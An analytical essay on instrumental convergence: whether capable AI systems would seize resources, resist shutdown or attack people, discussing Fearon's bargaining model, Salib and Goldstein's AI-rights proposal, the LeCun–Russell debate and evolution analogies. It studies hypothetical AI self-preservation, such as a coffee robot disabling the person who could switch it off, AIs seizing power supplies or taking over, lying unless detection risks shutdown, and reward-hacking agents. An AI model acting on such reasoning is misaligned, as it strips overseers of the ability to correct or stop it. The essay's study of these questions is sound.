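Sometimes the bargain itself would shift the balance of power. Fearon's example is the Golan Heights, high ground that gives a military advantage to whoever holds it. Goldstein thinks an AI's off switch poses the same problem. An AI that agrees to have one becomes weaker and is then less able to object if people demand something else.

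### Trade as an alternative to war

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose a way to make peace more attractive. They start with a simple model in which people and a capable AI have conflicting goals. In this model, "attacking" includes anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, such as people shutting the AI down.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
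|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a **prisoner's dilemma**, because each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but if both attack, both end up worse off than if neither had. By attacking, the AI gets 1,000 instead of nothing if people attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't.

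Salib and Goldstein think current law contributes to this problem by treating AIs as property. A company can delete or retrain an AI that has the wrong goals, and the state will support the company if the AI resists. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help much, because it already expects the worst.

They propose giving such AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A contract in which both sides promised not to destroy each other would be useless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a breach. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time.

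In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking a peaceful opponent. If both sides expect to keep trading indefinitely, they have a reason to keep the peace.

The result depends on how much the AI values later trades. Salib and Goldstein leave this out of their model and suggest that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. That is true only if the AI is patient enough. If each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an infinite series of trades is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, less than the 5,000 from attacking. A 0.1% chance after each trade that the relationship will end has the same effect.

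Each side also has to expect the other to keep trading. Suppose continued trade is worth 6,000 to an AI that must decide now whether to attack. If it trades and people attack, it gets nothing. With these numbers, it should trade only if it thinks people are more than 50% likely to do the same. Salib and Goldstein recognise this problem, and argue that giving AIs legal rights would help because it would signal that people intend to cooperate.

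A more serious problem is that the model gives the winner of an attack a single payoff of 5,000, while peaceful traders keep getting richer. But a victorious AI could use captured power stations and factories to produce more. To show that peace is better for the AI in the long run, Salib and Goldstein need to show that people would remain useful to it.

### Comparative advantage

Their main argument for this is based on **comparative advantage**. An agent has a comparative advantage at a task if it gives up less than others do by spending time or resources on it, even if it is worse at the task than everyone else.

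In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Doing the return herself would cost Alice $500 in lost earnings, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty, even though Betty is slower.

An AI might hire people for the same reason. Salib and Goldstein imagine one that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible and is better than people at everything, including maintaining its own computers. Because it can copy itself, it isn't short of time in the way that Alice is, so whether it would gain from hiring people depends on which other resource it is short of.

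Suppose an AI that searches for primes is short of computer chips. Controlling a repair robot would take chips away from the search. People don't need chips to live, so the AI can save chips by having people do the repairs, perhaps in exchange for vaccine formulas.

Now suppose the AI is short of energy. The robot uses 2 units of energy to do a repair, while a person needs 10 units to stay alive while doing the same repair, so the AI does better to use the robot. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They hope a very capable AI would solve its energy shortage another way, such as by developing fusion power.

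Comparative advantage shows that trading is better than not trading, but not that it is better than taking. Suppose people control a supply of 100 units of energy a year, and their work is worth 5 units a year to an AI. If the AI could seize the whole supply using few resources, it would gain 100 units a year and lose the 5 from people's work. It would prefer to trade only if an attack would probably fail or would destroy most of the supply, or if people's work were worth more than what they controlled. In his essay about the Sun, Yudkowsky similarly observed that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people will keep horses once they have cars.

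There is some evidence that trade promotes peace between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traditionally traded with each other. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But all the people in these studies needed food and shelter, and none could easily replace everyone on the other side. The evidence is therefore more relevant to an AI of roughly human ability than to a much more powerful one.

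Salib and Goldstein largely accept this limit. They say their proposal would make no difference to an AI that could defeat humanity easily and had nothing to gain from trade. But they think an AI would have to be extremely powerful before both were true.

An AI could also trade peacefully until it became that powerful and then attack, perhaps using what it had earned. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest combining rights with duties, such as a ban on AIs improving themselves without human oversight. In their model, trade keeps the peace only if the number of trades isn't fixed in advance, so if people can see that the AI will soon have no use for them, they have a reason to attack while they can still win.

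### Why an AI might want few rivals

In the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic about cooperation. They expect a superintelligence to prefer sharing the universe with as few other superintelligences as possible, ideally none, because a rival would take resources that the first could use to satisfy its own open-ended preferences.

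A superintelligence has a reason to worry about people even if they are too weak to fight it, because they could build another one that might take a share of the resources or destroy the first. The first can't control when people will do that, so it might act before it is fully prepared. This is another commitment problem, because people would struggle to promise convincingly that nobody would ever build a second superintelligence.

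Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a group of superintelligences could form a coalition and agree to divide the available resources, rather than keep each other in check as some people hope. The members would then have a reason to keep newcomers out, since each newcomer would want a share.

Suppose four AIs divide 100 units equally, and each gets 25. If a fifth joins and brings nothing, each gets 20. If it adds 30 units of new production, each gets 26 of the 130. The original members should welcome a newcomer that adds more than it takes. Salib and Goldstein's case for trade relies on people being able to add more than they take. The coalition argument is strongest when the members can already do everything a newcomer could do.

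AIs might also be better at bargaining with each other than with people. According to *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), advanced AIs may be able to make credible commitments that humans can't. For example, two AIs might be able to inspect each other's code to check that neither plans to break an agreement. This could prevent a war between them, but it wouldn't give them a reason to include people in the agreement.

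Salib and Goldstein write mostly about AIs that could still lose a war and still need human help, while Yudkowsky and Soares write mostly about an AI that can eventually do without people, so both pairs could be right about their own case. A central question is how long AIs would remain at the stage Salib and Goldstein describe, and whether an AI at that stage would expect to leave it.

### Competing is not the same as eliminating

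Two agents that want the same resource may each have a reason to wish the other didn't exist, but this doesn't necessarily give either a reason to attack. An attack has downsides, and there may be better ways to get the resource. It is therefore a mistake, though a common one, to treat all competition as a motive to eliminate the competitor.

Suppose two machines want a power supply of 100 units, and one of them is considering three plans:

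- **Share the supply.** It gets 50 units.
- **Outbid the other machine.** It gets all 100 units but pays the equivalent of 20, which leaves 80.
- **Destroy the other machine.** This works 60% of the time and gives it all 100 units. If it fails, the machine gets nothing. The attempt costs 10 units either way, so the expected result is 50.

The machine should outbid its rival. If an attack were certain to succeed and still used up 10 units, it would be worth 90 and would become the best plan. To predict that an agent will eliminate a competitor, we have to show that it would gain more by doing so than from any other plan, after subtracting what it would lose, including anything the competitor would have contributed.

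A machine may be dangerous to people even if it has no reason to eliminate them. Levinstein and Rushing note that an AI might kill people as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. A machine that used farmland for solar panels could cause a famine without regarding farmers as rivals or threats.

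## Does the argument need analogies?

People often explain instrumental convergence by comparing machines to more familiar things, such as motorists, oil companies or evolved animals. Critics answer that machines aren't like any of these. How much this objection matters depends on what the comparison was for.

One way to test whether the argument needs an analogy is to remove it and see whether any premise loses support. If one does, the analogy was serving as evidence, and it is only as strong as the relevant similarities between the two cases it compares. Otherwise, the analogy was only an illustration, and anyone who dislikes it can ignore it.

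### Refuelling and alien cables

In the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs with drivers, who have many different destinations but almost all have to stop for fuel at some point. The comparison illustrates the argument, which doesn't depend on machines being like cars. A machine with 10 units of energy needs 5 more for any task that takes 15.

In Arbital's thought experiment, a traveller finds pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. These look more like evidence, because the traveller draws a conclusion from them. Suppose the traveller initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the planet once had intelligent builders. If it did, there is a 20% chance that they left cables like these. If it didn't, there is a one-in-a-million chance that natural processes made something similar. After finding the cables, the traveller should put the odds at about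 2,000 to 1 in favour of builders.

The 20% is high because moving energy efficiently would help with so many goals. If cables were useful for only a thousandth as many goals, the 20% might fall to 0.02%, and the odds to about 2 to 1. The traveller therefore has to assume convergence to reach the conclusion. Nobody has found any such cables, so the story can't confirm that assumption, and leaving the story out doesn't weaken the argument.

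### Orangutans, conquerors and liars

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare humanity's position with that of orangutans. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that most people wish orangutans no harm but destroy their habitat because they want the land for something else. The comparison illustrates how an indifferent agent can hurt others by taking what they need. It is much weaker evidence that machines will want land, because people want land for human reasons, such as growing food.

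In an essay for Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that such comparisons tempt people to project their own evolved motives onto machines. He quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's remark that we already know of a highly advanced intelligence that didn't turn into "ruthless conquistadors": women. This example refutes the claim that intelligence always brings a desire for conquest. But instrumental convergence predicts something closer to acquiring resources and protecting oneself, which women also do when they earn money and lock their doors.

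The historian Yuval Noah Harari relied on evolution more directly at Davos in January 2026. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), he told the audience that four billion years of evolution had shown that anything that wants to survive learns to lie. The convergence argument gives a reason to expect this of machines without appealing to evolution, since a machine that chooses by expected results will lie when it expects lying to serve its goal best. It also implies an exception that Harari left out, which is that honesty may serve the goal better if people are likely to detect the lie and switch the machine off.

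### Three questions and a list of choices

Suppose a machine values only the number of pages it translates for its own collection. It has 100 units of electricity a day, and each unit translates one page. It is considering three plans:

- **Carry on as before.** It translates 100 pages.
- **Rent 50 more units from a neighbour.** In return it translates 20 pages for the neighbour, which leaves 130 for itself.
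- **Tap the neighbour's cable.** It gets the 50 units for nothing, but there is a 40% chance that the neighbour notices immediately and cuts off all its power. The expected result is 0.6 × 150 = 90 pages.

The machine should rent. This short list is enough to answer all three questions. The machine's resources are limited, because one more unit would produce one more page. More electricity would also help with other goals, since the sums stay the same if you replace pages with weather forecasts or songs. The neighbour's response determines whether trading is better than stealing. If the chance of being noticed falls to 10%, tapping the cable yields 135 pages and becomes the best plan.

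Nothing on the list concerns whether the machine evolved, feels ambitious or resembles a company. You would still need evidence for the numbers, but instead of studying apes you could meter the electricity and inspect the neighbour's alarm.

The same is true of most of the reasoning about resources and rivals. Rawls's veil of ignorance helps explain Tarsney's proofs, but they don't depend on it. Fearon was writing about wars between states, but the range of possible bargains follows from each side's odds of winning and losses from fighting, so a reader who thinks machines are nothing like states can put in different numbers. An exception is the optimists' claim that trade would keep the peace between people and AIs, which draws some of its support from an analogy with Indian cities, where there is evidence that trade reduces conflict.

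### The 2019 exchange about drives

LeCun and Zador made the best-known case against comparing machines with people in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the Scientific American article that started the 2019 Facebook debate. They argued that intelligence is an adaptation like horns or sharp claws, which can help an animal survive without making it want to dominate. In their view, people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. The two seem linked because intelligence was key to social dominance among our primate ancestors.

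LeCun and Zador pointed to other intelligent animals. Orangutans live largely solitary lives, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. AI systems never went through natural selection, so LeCun and Zador concluded that these systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects machines to be ambitious because people are. But it doesn't affect Russell's coffee robot, which disables the human who might switch it off. As Russell stressed in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the robot has "no built-in survival instinct", and its only goal is to fetch the coffee. Turner later reviewed the debate and pointed out a logical gap in the article's subtitle. Even if evolution produces a survival instinct, something that didn't evolve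 could still have one.

Arbital uses chess to explain the difference between a drive and an instrumental goal. A chess program defends its pawns to help it win, and it will give one up whenever that makes checkmate more likely. Someone who watches it defend them might wrongly conclude that it has a drive to protect pawns. A robot that protects itself only so that it can deliver coffee would likewise let itself be destroyed if that made the coffee more likely to arrive.

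LeCun claimed in the thread that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than hardwired ones, and asked how else one could explain why orangutans don't try to dominate each other. He used the orangutan as evidence, and nobody in the thread challenged it. But an animal that lives mostly alone may have little to gain from dominating others, in which case convergence wouldn't predict that it would try. LeCun and Zador's own article mentions that male orangutans and elephants do fight over females. These males are competing for something rivalrous, although they probably fight from instinct rather than because they have worked out that it would help.

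For a perfect planner, an instrumental goal has no strength of its own. A cleaning robot that plans perfectly values docking exactly as much as the cleaning that docking makes possible. LeCun's claim could still be true of imperfect planners. For example, many people want a comfortable retirement but don't save for it. We would have to study a trained machine to find out whether it is more like the perfect planner or these people.

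Zador compared disabling the human to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is a correct answer but not a natural one. He thought people notice the violent solution first because humans so often resort to it. The comparison doesn't fit Russell's example, because 642 and −638 are no better than 2 and 2, whereas disabling the human gives the robot a better chance of delivering the coffee. The comparison works better for a robot with several equally good ways to protect itself, since the convergence argument doesn't predict which one it will choose.

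Both sides also appealed to companies. When LeCun wrote that existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed, Russell answered with climate change. Nobody designed fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity, but he argued that they began planning for global warming five decades ago and outwitted everyone else. A single counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something never happens, though this one can't show how a machine without human motives would behave, because people run companies. LeCun drew nearly the opposite lesson, that societies have long used laws to correct the aims of companies and governments, and he thought machines would be easier to correct. (He admitted that controlling companies and governments sometimes fails.)

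The two sides came closest to their real disagreement when they discussed how AI systems work. Russell's example assumes a robot that always chooses the best plan for its goal. He wrote that nearly all AI systems of the time optimised a fixed objective, and that the worry was what would happen as they became better at achieving it. LeCun answered that essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous. He said engineers trained systems in advance to do well on an objective, and the systems then carried out their task without using the objective.

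Turner thought that everyone in the debate should have been asking how likely it is that seeking power would be a machine's best plan, or that training would teach it to seek power, given its surroundings and the goals it might have. A list of choices can help answer the first question, but the second requires evidence about training.

### Goals that outlast a task

Boudry thinks the convergence argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "goal". In a loose sense, a chess program has the goal of winning, but this goal applies only to the current game, or even the current move. No chess program resists being switched off just before checkmate. Human goals carry over from one situation to another. Boudry argues that people expect the same of machines because, until recently, every goal-directed agent they knew was a product of natural selection.

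This seriously challenges the premise that an agent chooses its actions by their expected results. The translating machine had to pick the plan with the most pages because that choice was built into the example. But Boudry's explanation of why people accept the argument doesn't show that the premise is false, so we still need evidence about whether training produces agents with lasting goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares have an argument for lasting goals that doesn't need an analogy. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the online material for their book, they point out that companies will train AIs to solve harder and harder problems. A system that could cure ageing would probably have to make plans, run its own experiments and keep going when they failed. Such a system would reliably steer towards certain outcomes and adapt to obstacles. *Resources for Chapter 3*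 defines "wanting" this way, so the system could want things without having feelings.

Suppose a project involves 20 obstacles, and each attempt to get past one works 70% of the time. A system that gives up at the first failure finishes 0.08% of such projects, while one that tries up to three times at each obstacle finishes about 58%. If engineers reward finished projects, training will strongly favour persistence.

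But a system can be persistent during a project without having a goal that outlasts the project. It could work around every obstacle and still stop when told to. Boudry recommends goals of this kind, which apply only while the system is running and are always subject to further instructions. The argument from hard tasks therefore supports the premise well within a task, but gives much less support to the idea that a system will pursue the same goal across situations.

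### The analogy with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution as their main example of training that produces lasting but wrong goals. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it gave them separate desires for things like hot meals and sharper axes rather than a single overriding desire for descendants. Acting on those separate desires tended to lead to more descendants.

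These desires persisted when people's surroundings changed. Early humans who enjoyed sugar found more energy-rich food. Their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy, and birth control, which lets people have sex without having children. According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the book that AI training is similarly indirect. Engineers can reward an AI when people approve of its answers, but they can't directly give it a desire to be helpful. It might end up with some other desire that happened to earn approval in training, and later satisfy that desire in a way that has little to do with human welfare, much as people use sucralose to satisfy their taste for sugar.

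If we leave evolution out, the argument from hard tasks still supports persistence, and the CoinRun agent still shows that a system can learn an unintended goal. Leaving it out most weakens the claim that very capable AIs will almost certainly learn unintended goals. Evolution is only one process, and it worked on brains rather than computers.

Yudkowsky and Soares are themselves wary of general comparisons with biology. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they explain that natural selection had to fit everything it learned into a genome of about 750 megabytes. Gradient descent, the usual way to train an AI, calculates how a small change to each of the system's billions of numbers would affect its output and adjusts them all directly, so it can store far more detail.

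They use this difference to argue against a hopeful analogy between humans and AIs. Natural selection made some people genuinely honest partly because a handful of genes couldn't encode a complete guide to lying. Gradient descent has much more room to encode one, so training AIs in the same surroundings as early humans probably wouldn't make them honest for the same reason.

The difference also weakens their own analogy. People may have a general liking for sweetness, rather than a long list of rules about what to eat, partly because the genome has little room. A system with more room might rely on many narrow habits and have few general desires. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, was mostly a huge collection of fairly shallow patterns, though they add that the models of 2025 already seemed less shallow.

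### Two training runs

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that human evolution and AI training work too differently for one to be evidence about the other. (A "sharp left turn" is a predicted leap in an AI's abilities that its safety training fails to keep up with.)

Evolution shapes how a brain learns, but the brain does the learning itself. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes more than a billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Everything other animals learn is lost when they die. Human culture preserves some of what people learn, but each child's brain still has to do its own learning.

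Someone who likes ice cream today is therefore a new learner who grew up in different surroundings, not a system that evolution trained on the savannah and then moved to a city. Pope concludes that early and modern humans are two separate training runs, so the differences between them can't show what happens when engineers train one system and then use it somewhere new. To repeat evolution's failure, a developer would have to build a second learner inside the first, leave human values out of its rewards, give it billions of times more computation than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised.

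Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other companies can learn almost nothing about safety from the explosions, because they don't use landmines.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* answers that this standard would rule out nearly every argument from past cases, because it would let us dismiss any case whose cause we understood and which didn't directly apply to AI. It adds that if a company like that had come to dominate the car market, we would have learned something about how far to trust companies.

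The strength of this reply depends on how sure we are of Pope's explanation. If the explanation is complete and AI training has nothing similar, evolution provides no further evidence. If there is a 10% chance that Pope has overlooked a cause that AI training shares, evolution is still some evidence, but much weaker than an observed case of an AI learning the wrong goal. Pope's objection is most convincing against using birth control as a model of an AI that changes its behaviour after training. It is less convincing against the taste for sweetness, which shows that selecting for one thing can create a learner that finds something else rewarding.

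### Breeding and going feral

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and Friederich criticise a different use of evolution, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. He argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition could give the most influential AIs selfish tendencies. Hendrycks expects AI development to meet the three basic conditions for natural selection: AIs differ from one another, some do better than others, and later AIs inherit features from earlier ones.

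Boudry and Friederich reply that these conditions are too weak to imply selfishness. Breeding only the calmest cattle satisfies all three, yet it produces docile animals. They think AI development is more like this kind of breeding, because people choose which systems to keep and can select for obedience. But they agree with Hendrycks that AIs could become very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry welcomes a similar distinction by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who contrast breeding with open ecosystems where nobody controls which AIs reproduce.

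*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) cites Boudry and Friederich against Yudkowsky and Soares, arguing that nothing in the selection of AIs would make them want to dominate people, and that being selected for usefulness is more likely to make them sycophantic. This is a good reason not to expect domination as a final goal, but it doesn't answer the convergence argument, which Boudry and Friederich explicitly set aside. People might select a coffee robot for its usefulness and get one that is extremely determined to deliver coffee.

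Even the comparison with breeding is only partly reassuring. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* points out that breeders, like AI developers, choose both the surroundings and the behaviour they reward, and that many breeds of dog hardly ever attack people unprompted. But superintelligent dogs might replace humans with owners who would love them and play with them more. Breeders selected dogs for how they behaved with a dog's abilities, and nobody could test what they would do with that much power.

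### Replacing analogies with evidence

An analogy can suggest what to look for. The sucralose example gives us good reason to test whether an AI's goal still matches the intended one when its surroundings change. But to estimate how likely a mismatch is, we need cases with the same causes, and the closest ones available are other trained systems. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* similarly concludes that no analogy can fully substitute for studying how trained models behave.

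Suppose researchers give an AI a series of translation tasks and let it request extra computing power. In half the trials the extra power would help it finish, and in the other half the AI can tell that the power would make no difference.

| Requests when power would help | Requests when it wouldn't | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of trials | 10% of trials | It chooses power for its expected results |
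| 80% of trials | 80% of trials | It has a habit of requesting power, or values it for its own sake |
| 10% of trials | 10% of trials | It has little tendency to seek power in these tasks |

The first row would support the premise about expected results even without the analogies to orangutans and oil companies. The researchers could test whether the AI's goal lasts by telling it that the task is over and offering it power that would allow further improvements to the translation. They could also repeat the experiment with other goals, and with tests that the AI is unlikely to recognise as tests.

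Using these results to predict how a more capable AI would behave would still involve an analogy between the old system and the new one. The analogy would be much closer than one with evolution, especially if engineers had trained both systems in the same way, and the researchers could check it by running the same trials on each new model.

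## From what would be useful to what an agent will do

The argument describes a machine's situation: its resources are limited, more of them would help with most goals, and other agents guard them. To predict whether the machine will take more resources, you also need to know how it chooses and what else it cares about.

### Thorstad's three grades

Thorstad separates three claims that writers often run together under the name of instrumental convergence:

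- **Goal Realization.** Some things, such as money or power, would make a wide range of goals more likely to succeed.
- **Goal Pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.** They would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his goals. But he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He might occasionally compromise these values, but he wouldn't abandon them for a large gain. Supposing that he could get away with it removes the fear of being caught, so only his other values hold him back.

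| Grade | What the three questions contribute | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Resources would help | Limits and usefulness across goals support it directly | A defensible meaning for "most goals" |
| Agents would pursue them | Guards and rivals affect whether the attempt is worthwhile | Agents that act on expected results, with no other value that outweighs the gain |
| Agents would pursue them to a catastrophic degree | Rivalry explains how one agent's gain could be humanity's loss | Agents for which the gain outweighs everything lost by disempowering people |

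The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument for existential risk from AI, Thorstad's main target, depends on the last row. Carlsmith uses convergence twice. He argues that badly designed systems will seek power because it would be valuable for many different goals. He also argues that good systems are hard to design because it is hard to find a useful goal for which power would not be valuable. Both steps start from the claim that power would be useful, but the conclusion is about what machines will do to people.

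Defenders of convergence accept some of this. In his Arbital entry, Yudkowsky describes convergence as a property of the whole range of possible agents, not a forecast of what any particular laboratory will build. Designers might deliberately build a machine that doesn't gather resources, but Yudkowsky claims this would take work because most designs would gather them by default. The dispute is therefore about how much work it would take, which depends on several assumptions about the machine.

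### Must the agent maximise expected utility?

Omohundro used the driver who circles between Memphis, New York and Chicago to argue that capable machines will come to behave like maximisers of expected utility. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rebuilds this argument from three claims about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is roughly as capable as people at thinking:

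1. If an agent breaks any of the four standard rules of consistent preference, someone can lead it through a series of trades to a guaranteed loss.
2. Artificial general intelligence will not be open to this kind of exploitation.
3. Knowing that a system behaves as if it maximised expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

Bales rejects all three. The first fails when applied to a rule called continuity. Suppose you prefer £10 to £5, and £5 to death. Continuity implies that you would give up the £5 for a gamble between £10 and death if the chance of death were small enough. An agent that refuses every such gamble breaks the rule. It might pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of death and another to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance. This is odd, but each penny reduces its risk of death, so the agent does not suffer a guaranteed loss.

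Against the second claim, Bales points to company boards. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol vote on three plans:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

The board prefers X to Y by two votes to one, Y to Z by two to one, and Z to X by two to one. Its preferences are circular, like those of Omohundro's driver, although each director's preferences are consistent. Yet companies in highly competitive markets decide by majority vote. Presumably, hardly anyone exploits this circularity, or voting has benefits that make up for it.

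Consistent preferences also protect an agent less than they seem to. A fraudster can cheat someone with perfectly consistent preferences by lying to her, and a better-informed investor can profit at her expense. Developers who want an AI to stop losing money might do better to teach it about the stock market than to make its preferences consistent. Exact maximisation also takes an impractical amount of computation if the agent has to distinguish many possible states of the world.

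The third claim fails because almost anything counts as maximising expected utility. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. It seems to have wasted threepence, unless it wanted a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three. Anyone can invent a utility function like this for any behaviour, so saying that a machine maximises expected utility rules nothing out unless we also say what it values.

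Bales thinks a weaker argument survives, which is that the pressure to make systems competent will push them towards maximising expected utility, especially in situations they often meet. That may be enough for the convergence argument, which doesn't require perfect maximisers. Turner thinks agents that choose by expected utility are hard to align because they are so easily retargeted, not because they maximise too hard.

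The apple trader is a bigger problem for the argument. If utility can attach to anything, including each separate action, then a theorem about consistency can't show that a machine will want more resources. Bales suggests that convergence could follow if machines have goals that cover long periods and large areas and are hard to satisfy. An example is a machine that gains one unit of utility for every chess game won, anywhere and at any time. Bales suspects that finding out whether training produces such goals may be more useful than refining the mathematics.

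### Having a goal and understanding one's situation

*Against Instrumental Convergence*, a LessWrong post, argues that most possible minds have no goals in the relevant sense. It accepts that a machine maximising a simple utility function would gather resources. But for most minds, as with the apple trader, the only utility function that fits just restates everything the mind does, so nothing simple follows from the existence of such a function.

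Suppose engineers search through possible minds for one that can run a paperclip factory. According to the post, they would probably find a mind that runs the factory just well enough to pass their test. At least one possible mind would go on to fill the universe with paperclips, but others would run the factory and then, with nothing left to do, shut down or do something unrelated, such as write Harry Potter fan fiction.

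Some readers objected that "most minds" means nothing until someone says how to draw a mind at random, a problem that also affects counts of goals. Others pointed out that engineers look for systems that achieve things rather than drawing minds at random, and that such systems are more likely to work backwards from a desired result to the steps that would produce it. One reader thought this habit alone might be enough for convergence, even in a system without anything like a utility function.

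The post's author answered that a chess program works backwards from checkmate but searches only chess moves. The author made a similar point about AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. If a random change during training had made AlphaZero try to get more computing power, the change wouldn't have helped it win games in the simulation, so training would probably have discarded the change.

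This explains well why game-playing programs are harmless, but it depends on the game. If engineers train an agent on office computers, where requesting more memory lets it finish more tasks, the same process will keep that habit instead of discarding it. Another reader made a related distinction between a chess program, which plans in terms of chess, and an unsafe program, which plans in terms of the natural world.

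Planning in the real world isn't quite enough either. According to Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness*, many convergent strategies should appear once an agent that plans by consequences understands four things about itself:

- It is an AI.
- It runs on a computer.
- The programmers around it are agents whose behaviour it can predict.
- It is part of a complicated world that can affect its goals.

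A translation program that doesn't know it runs on a computer has no reason to protect the computer. Once it understands that it can't translate anything after a shutdown, it can work out that preventing the shutdown would help.

Yudkowsky also describes how a system could come to behave the same way without this understanding. Suppose an AI finishes 60% of its tasks with its usual computing power and 90% with extra power. If engineers reward finished tasks, whatever the AI did to get the extra power will tend to become more common, even if the AI doesn't understand why it works. The behaviour would be a habit rather than a plan, so it might fail in unfamiliar surroundings.

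In 2016, Yudkowsky thought machine learning was still well short of the abilities that convergence requires. The point about self-knowledge is now much less reassuring, since an ordinary chatbot can explain that it is an AI running on a computer. But it could know this without ever using it in a plan.

### What if the agent cares about something else?

An agent can plan well, understand its situation and still not rob a bank, even if the money would be useful to it. Anyone who predicts catastrophe has to show that nothing the agent values outweighs the gain. The usual argument is that machines will be misaligned, meaning their goals will differ from the ones people would want them to have.

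Thorstad replies that this is true of almost any machine but proves very little. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody needs to fear it. He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be serious enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", the machine gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In "rapid swamping", some other goal can grow valuable enough to outweigh that harm.

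Suppose a machine counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of 1,000 and each paperclip as a gain of 1. It would leave people in control if taking over yielded only 900 extra paperclips, but not if it yielded a million, which is a case of rapid swamping. If the machine counted disempowerment as a loss of only 5, it would take over even for 900 paperclips, which is a case of catastrophic underweighting.

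Machines have learned the wrong thing in practice. Engineers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Stuart Russell imagines a far more dangerous case, in which a superintelligent machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so it can run more trials.

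Thorstad thinks such mistakes are less likely in systems that understand language. He draws on the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argued in 2023 that language agents, which use a language model to plan and act, reduce the risk of catastrophe. Language models grasp moral judgements well, so they are less likely to exploit a badly worded instruction. Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It refused, replying that it wanted to save lives without causing needless harm.

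This is a strong reply to Russell's example as a story about misunderstanding. A machine that knows what people mean by "cure cancer" would not cause the tumours by misreading the request. But knowing what people want is different from wanting it, as the orthogonality thesis implies. A confidence trickster, for example, can understand his victims' wishes very well without sharing them. GPT-4o's answer shows that it can recognise and describe the right choice, but is much weaker evidence about what the model would do if it had the power and a strong reason to choose otherwise.

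Even so, the example means pessimists can't rely on machines taking every instruction literally. They need a reason to expect that a system will learn what people value and then give it too little weight in its own decisions. Thorstad adds that the agents in the best-known examples of wrong goals were very simple, and that broader training leaves less room for such mistakes. An agent that has only seen chests and keys can confuse the two goals, but a model trained on nearly everything people have written has seen many cases that separate them.

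### Brakes for the coffee robot

Designers could write concern for people into a machine's objective instead of hoping that the machine will learn it. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun compares the warnings about coffee robots to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people. He argues that such cars would kill people, but that nobody is stupid enough to leave out the brakes.

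A very small penalty can be enough to stop a robot from harming someone. With no risk of retaliation, disabling the human raised the robot's chance of delivering the coffee only from 99% to 100%. If delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, any penalty above 0.01 for harming her outweighs that gain, so its designers don't have to work out what a human life is worth.

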